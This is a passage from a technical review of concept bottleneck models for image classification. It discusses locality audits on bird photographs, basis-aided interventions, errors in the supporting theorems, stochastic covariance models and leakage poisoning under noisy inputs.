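Drawn cards are an easy case, though. Furby and colleagues also compared the credited pixels with radiologists' outlines on the CheXpert chest X-rays, which are labelled individually. Even the best-placed concept had less than 40% of its positive credit inside the outline. The X-ray labels are unreliable, however, because software extracted them from written reports and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present.

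### An audit of the bird photographs

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the species-wide labels with what annotators recorded for each photograph and finds that they agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. CBMs and CEMs match the species-wide labels about 95% of the time, and the researchers argue that a model can do so well only by recognising the species and reporting what is typical of it. This argument is plausible but a little too strong, because some of the 18% disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, which a careful observer would not repeat. However, restricting the comparison to annotations marked as certain raised agreement only to 84%.

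They then built a model that scores each concept at every position in the photograph, using a 33-by-33-pixel patch, and keeps the highest score. Each concept's final score therefore depends on a single patch, which is too small to show the whole bird. They trained a linear classifier on these scores to see how well they predict the species.

The classifier identified 72% of birds from the concept scores of an ordinary network, which processes the whole image. It identified 43% from the scores of the patch-based network, while concept accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 90.4%. The annotators' records for each photograph were enough to identify 37.5%. Much of the species information in the ordinary network's concept scores therefore seems to come from outside any one patch. The researchers warn that switching networks may change more than the patch size.

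Even when a model has to compute each concept score from a single patch of the image, it can use the wrong patch. The researchers checked whether the patch behind each score lay close to the marked body part. With species-wide labels, it did for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model was using the head to predict the colours of the body, wings and tail. Labelling each photograph separately reduced the problem but did not remove it. The figure rose to 46% for body concepts, fell to 59% for head concepts, and stayed below 10% for tails and legs.

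The audit also tried masking with a blur instead of a black patch. Blurring the part that a concept names lowered a CEM's value for that concept by 0.034 on average, only 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part did. This closely matches what Raman and colleagues found for CEMs with a different mask. The blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the model did respond to the blurred part, but a user watching the concept values would have seen almost no change.

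A different kind of reliability test gives a more favorable result on CUB. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained several CBMs separately and exchanged their concept predictors, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The predictors clearly agree on each concept's value. But because they learned from the same labels, they may all be predicting that value from the bird's head, and exchanging them cannot show whether they are.

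### Training models to localise

Other researchers have added locality to the training objective. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose a network that produces a map for each concept and computes the concept's value partly from that map. They tested it on RIVAL-10, a set of photographs with outlines around 18 visual attributes. On the usual measure, which divides the overlap between map and outline by their combined area, it scored 16.2%, slightly below the 17.1% of the best older model. It scored higher than that model, 44.6% against 39.3%, on the share of the map's area that falls inside the outline. The maps are therefore tighter, but they do not cover the attributes any better.

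Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, work without human concept labels. They cut each image into patches and use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to estimate which patches show which concept. The network learns a typical appearance for each concept from these estimates, and an additional loss term trains it to base the concept's value on patches with that appearance. On CUB, the most influential area contained the right body part for 72.4% of concepts, compared with 65.3% and 53.8% for two earlier label-free models. Species accuracy was about the same.

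They also blacked out the part of the image each concept describes. The new model's concept values fell to 79% of their original size on average, compared with 87% and 90% for the earlier models. Its typical value fell from roughly 0.85 to 0.68, so even a model trained for locality tended to predict a feature that was no longer visible.

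## When does inferring one concept from another help, and when does it mislead?

Guessing the colour of a hidden tail from the rest of the bird is often reasonable, because birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails. In the ICML paper, Raman and colleagues use such relations to make each human correction more useful. In the TMLR paper, they warn that a concept predictor can rely on these relations instead of on the part that the concept names.

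### Filling in concepts from their neighbours

In an ordinary intervention, a person corrects some concepts and the model keeps its own predictions for the rest. The group's *basis-aided intervention* replaces the remaining predictions as well. For each concept $j$ that the person has not supplied, the algorithm finds the $q$ supplied concepts whose vectors lie nearest to it in a chosen concept basis, and averages their values:

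$$\hat{c}_j = \frac{1}{|I(j)|}\sum_{j' \in I(j)} c_{j'}$$

Here $I(j)$ is the set of those neighbours. The label predictor then runs on the supplied and inferred values together.

Suppose a person supplies three concept values for a photograph: "grey wings" (1), "grey body" (1) and "hooked beak" (0). With $q = 2$, the supplied concepts nearest to "grey tail" are "grey wings" and "grey body", so the algorithm sets "grey tail" to 1, even if the model had given it 0.2. If the wings were grey but the body was not, the algorithm would set it to 0.5.

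Plain averaging can't express "if white, then not black". If "white body" is one of the neighbours used for "black body", a 1 for white raises the value for black, although the two exclude each other. The ICML paper's first figure gives the inference from "white body" to "black body" as an example of what relations between concepts make possible, but the algorithm can't make it. The CUB experiments partly hide this defect because the group supplied all the concepts for a body part's colour or shape at once, so concepts that exclude each other usually arrived together.

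An appendix refines the method for cases where no supplied concept is very similar to the missing one. It combines the neighbours' average, $\hat{c}_j$, with the model's own prediction, $g(x)_j$, using the average cosine similarity $w_j$ between concept $j$ and its neighbours. The printed formula is $(1-w_j)\hat{c}_j + g(x)_j$, which is not a weighted average. The weights add up to more than 1 unless $w_j$ is 1, and closer neighbours count for less. With $w_j = 0.5$, $\hat{c}_j = 1$ and $g(x)_j = 0.9$, the result is 1.4, which cannot be a probability. Given the stated purpose, the intended formula is probably $w_j\hat{c}_j + (1-w_j)g(x)_j$, which gives 0.95. Even this version would mishandle concepts that exclude each other. In the label basis, which is built from the annotations, two concepts that never occur together have a similarity of zero, so the formula would ignore the neighbour instead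 of inferring that the concept is absent.

### Where it helped

The group tested the algorithm on CEMs. On CUB, they supplied randomly chosen concept groups, from none to all 28 in steps of four, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The label basis improved species accuracy when they supplied between 20% and 80% of the groups. With fewer groups, there was too little information to infer the other concepts, and with more, few concepts remained to be inferred.

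The TCAV and CEM bases reduced accuracy by up to 10%. Their neighbours on CUB were close to random, so the algorithm replaced mostly correct predictions with the values of unrelated concepts.

The label basis helped most when the model was poorly trained. The group compared CEMs trained for 25, 50 and 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Those trained for 50 epochs were more accurate with the label basis than those trained for 100 without it. They suggest that a team with experts available could train for fewer epochs.

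The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. Fully trained models made no mistakes on coloured MNIST and dSprites, which left nothing to correct, so the group cut the training data to a tenth and trained for only 25 epochs on MNIST and one on dSprites. The label basis generally improved these weakened models, though on dSprites only after the group supplied more than 20% of the concepts. On CheXpert, even ordinary interventions did not seem to raise accuracy.

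The CUB experiment also measured only how often the model named the right species. If every bird of a species has the same annotations, inferring that a bird has its species' typical tail helps the model identify the species, even when the bird in the photograph has an unusual tail. The inference can therefore improve the species prediction while making the description of that bird less accurate.

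### The theorems behind the method

Raman and colleagues support the algorithm with two theorems, both of which contain sign errors. The first concerns how often concept $j$ is present when concept $i$ is. It states that estimates of this probability from the label basis approach the true values as the number of images, $n$, grows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable error, $\delta$ the acceptable probability of exceeding it, $k$ the number of concepts, and $\theta$ the smallest of the true probabilities. The printed condition lacks a minus sign. Since the logarithm in it is negative, any number of images would satisfy it. The proof's own steps lead to

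$$n > -\frac{3}{\varepsilon^2\theta}\,\ln\!\left(1-(1-\delta)^{1/k^2}\right)$$

For the 112 concepts of CUB, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\theta = 0.1$, this requires about 37,000 images, roughly three times as many as CUB contains. If two concepts never occur together, $\theta$ is zero and the required number is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee. This happens with coloured MNIST, where no image shows two digits, and with mutually exclusive colours on CUB.

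The second theorem covers the case where these estimates contain random errors. For each missing concept, one picks the supplied concept that appears to predict it best. The theorem limits how much worse this choice can be than the truly best one. As printed, its left side is a loss, which cannot be negative, while its right side cannot be positive. Reversing the sign on the right gives the intended limit on the average loss.

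The idea behind it is sound. Suppose the missing concept is present 90% of the time when the best supplied concept is, and 85% of the time when a rival is. If the estimates of these rates are typically off by 5 percentage points, the rival will look better about a quarter of the time, but choosing it lowers the rate by only 5 points. A much worse rival would lower the rate more but would rarely look better.

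Neither theorem closely matches the algorithm. The second analyses the choice of a single best concept, whereas the algorithm averages several. Neither theorem shows that the label becomes more accurate, so the case for basis-aided intervention rests on the experiments.

### When the relation becomes a shortcut

When an algorithm infers the tail from a wing colour that a person supplied, the user knows that the value is a guess, but a concept predictor's output doesn't show when it has made the same inference.

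In the TMLR paper, Raman and colleagues try to show how accurate such a predictor could be. They assume that some concepts are known perfectly and provide $s$ clues to a target concept. One clue might be "if the wings are white, the tail is white". Each clue is right with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ when it applies, and it applies to at least a fraction $\beta$ of images. The predictor goes through the clues in order, follows the first that applies, and answers "absent" if none does. According to the theorem, its error is at most

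$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

If five clues are each 95% reliable and each applies to half of all images, then $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $s = 5$. The limit is $0.05 + 0.03$, or about 0.08, so the predictor would be right about 92% of the time without using the tail.

However, the proof multiplies the probabilities that each clue fails to apply, which is valid only if the known concepts are independent. Suppose instead that five concepts are identical, and each is present in half of all images. The target is always present when they are present, and present half of the time when they are absent. Then $\alpha = 0$, and the theorem bounds the error at 0.03. But the five concepts provide only one clue, which does not apply in half of the images. Any guess on those images is wrong half of the time, so the lowest possible error is 0.25.

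Related concepts, such as the colours of a bird's body parts, are rarely independent. If a few concepts almost determine another, a predictor can still be accurate without using that concept's region. The theorem shows that such predictors exist, but not that training produces them. The playing-card experiment by Furby and colleagues is better evidence that training can. The theorem also doesn't explain the high locality leakage on the synthetic shapes, where knowing one shape doesn't help predict another.

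### Breaking up the combinations

If shortcuts come from concepts that always appear together, training images with more varied combinations should make them less useful. Raman and colleagues tested this with a measure they call *locality intervention*, which has nothing to do with a person's corrections:

$$h_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\max_{x' \in X \,:\, c'_j = c_j}\bigl|g(x')_j - g(x)_j\bigr|$$

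For an image $x$ and a concept $j$, this metric searches the dataset $X$ for the image $x'$ that has the same annotation for $j$ but the most different prediction. If one white-tailed bird scores 0.95 for "white tail" and another scores 0.60, the difference is 0.35. Its advantage over locality leakage is that both images are real.

The measure does not hold the local region fixed, though. Two white tails can differ in shape, angle and lighting, so a predictor that uses only the tail may still give them different values. A predictor that recognises white-tailed species by their heads could give every white tail 0.95 and get a perfect score of 0. A low score shows that predictions are consistent among images with the same annotation, whatever part of the image the predictor uses.

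The group trained models on between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in each training set, and the score fell as the share rose. At 50%, it was 0.06 on the synthetic images with eight shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO. But to exclude a combination, the group removed every image that showed it, so models trained on fewer combinations also had fewer images to learn from. The result is therefore consistent with the group's advice to use large datasets with diverse combinations, but it does not show how much diversity contributes.

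Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) had tried a related test on dSprites in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?*, the text of the 2023 workshop paper. They were testing for what they call *semantic locality*, which means that a concept's prediction should not depend on concepts that have no meaningful relation to it. The 18 concepts, which cover position, size, shape, rotation and colour, can form 288 combinations. The group trained models on at most 20 of these and tested them on all 288.

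| Combinations in training | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 15 | 65% |
| 20 | 64% |

More combinations helped only a little, and all four figures are low. Each image has one horizontal position, one vertical position, one size, one shape, one rotation and one colour, so 12 of the 18 concepts are absent. If the score is a simple average over concepts, always answering "absent" would get 67%.

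When the model made mistakes, the concept combinations it predicted tended to be closer to those in the training set than the true combinations were. For example, a model that has seen hearts only on the left might report "left" for a heart on the right. Training the two stages independently raised label accuracy only from 3% to 8%, so the label's influence on concept learning cannot be the main cause.

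### Models that learn the relations

Other researchers have built relations between concepts into the model itself. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, have the network predict a score for each concept together with a *covariance matrix*, which records how the scores vary together. The scores can be any number, and a standard function then converts them to probabilities. If a person's correction changes the score of concept $a$ from $\mu_a$ to $\eta_a$, the expected score of concept $b$ changes by

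$$\frac{\Sigma_{ba}}{\Sigma_{aa}}\,(\eta_a - \mu_a)$$

where $\Sigma_{ba}$ is the covariance of the two scores and $\Sigma_{aa}$ is the variance of the first. Covariances can be negative, so this method can express what averaging cannot. Suppose $\Sigma_{ba} = -0.5$ and $\Sigma_{aa} = 1$, and a correction raises the score for "white wings" by 3. The score for "black wings" then falls by 1.5, which could take its probability from 62% to 27%.

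Before any corrections, the stochastic model identified 69.9% of CUB birds, compared with 67.7% for a similar CBM without the covariance matrix. As Vandenhirtz and colleagues corrected concepts, starting with the model's least certain predictions, both concept and species accuracy rose faster than in the other models, especially over the first few corrections. The same held for CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs with concept labels from CLIP. The comparison is unfair to CEMs in one respect, because the researchers left out the random corrections normally used in CEM training.

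Existing models can gain some of these benefits. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a covariance matrix to a trained CBM without retraining from scratch. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds a small module that updates the remaining concepts after each correction. Like basis-aided intervention, this module reduces the number of corrections needed to reach a given accuracy, but it learns how to update the concepts instead of averaging neighbours.

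Causal relations between concepts have a direction, which covariance does not capture. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025), the concepts follow a model of real causal mechanisms. Causal Concept Graph Models, which Espinosa Zarlenga helped to develop, likewise pass a correction along the arrows of a causal graph. The direction matters less for filling in missing concepts, because a correction is information about what is in the picture, and a symptom is evidence for a disease just as a disease is evidence for a symptom. The direction becomes essential when a user asks what would happen if someone changed one of the concepts.

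None of these methods determines which part of the image a concept's value comes from. A covariance matrix learned from CUB can reflect which features belong to the same species even if the initial scores depend on the wrong body part.

### When true corrections fail

Even a true correction may not help if the other information that reaches the label predictor is unreliable. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem using test images that differ from the training images, for example because of noise or blur. Correcting a concept in a plain CBM replaces its value with a fixed number, so a model with every concept corrected performs as well on noisy images as on clean ones. A CEM computes a concept's "present" and "absent" vectors from the image, so noise still affects them after a correction. The researchers call this *leakage poisoning*.

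Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part, $\bar{v}$, and a part computed from the image, $r(x)$:

$$v = \bar{v} + (1 - H(p))\,r(x)$$

$H(p)$ measures the uncertainty of the concept's predicted probability, from 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 to 1 when $p = 0.5$. The image-dependent part shrinks as this uncertainty rises, with about half of it remaining at $p = 0.9$. Noisy images tend to produce uncertain predictions, so this part shrinks when it is least reliable. Training also rewards the model for predicting the label from the fixed parts alone.

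On noisy images of animals with a tenth of the usual concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM improved accuracy after corrections by up to about 48% over a CEM. Without corrections, the benefit was much smaller. On CUB with a quarter of its concepts, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced a CEM's accuracy from 74.4% to 24.1% and MixCEM's from 74.5% to 29.7%. MixCEM also needs someone who can still recognise the concepts in the altered image, and it does not always recover its accuracy on clean images. In the 2026 defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the effect of leakage under such shifts is a legitimate concern and does not try to rebut it.

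Corrections can do harm on ordinary images as well. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the resulting increase in average label error. If a model often reports a white tail for a dark-tailed species, the label predictor may learn to recognise the species partly from that mistake, and correcting the tail colour then removes a useful clue.

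Verghese and colleagues prove that such harm can be arbitrarily large however close a model comes to meeting the two conditions that the 2026 defence proposed for harmless leakage. That defence recommends penalising label errors made after all concepts have been corrected, but doing so did not reliably prevent harm when a person corrected only some concepts. They therefore also penalise any correction along the way that increases the label error, and report that the two penalties together made harm rarer and smaller.

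Their analysis assumes that correcting a concept leaves the extra, unnamed information in the model unchanged. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption by including that information in the covariance matrix, so correcting a concept updates the unnamed information too. With only 22 concepts on CUB, their model identified 68.2% of birds before any corrections, compared with 49.0% for the original stochastic model and 64.8% for a CEM. After all 22 concepts were corrected, it identified more than 90%.

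On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, the first few corrections slightly lowered the model's average concept accuracy, and later ones raised it again. Since the supplied values were true, the decline probably came from what the model inferred from them.
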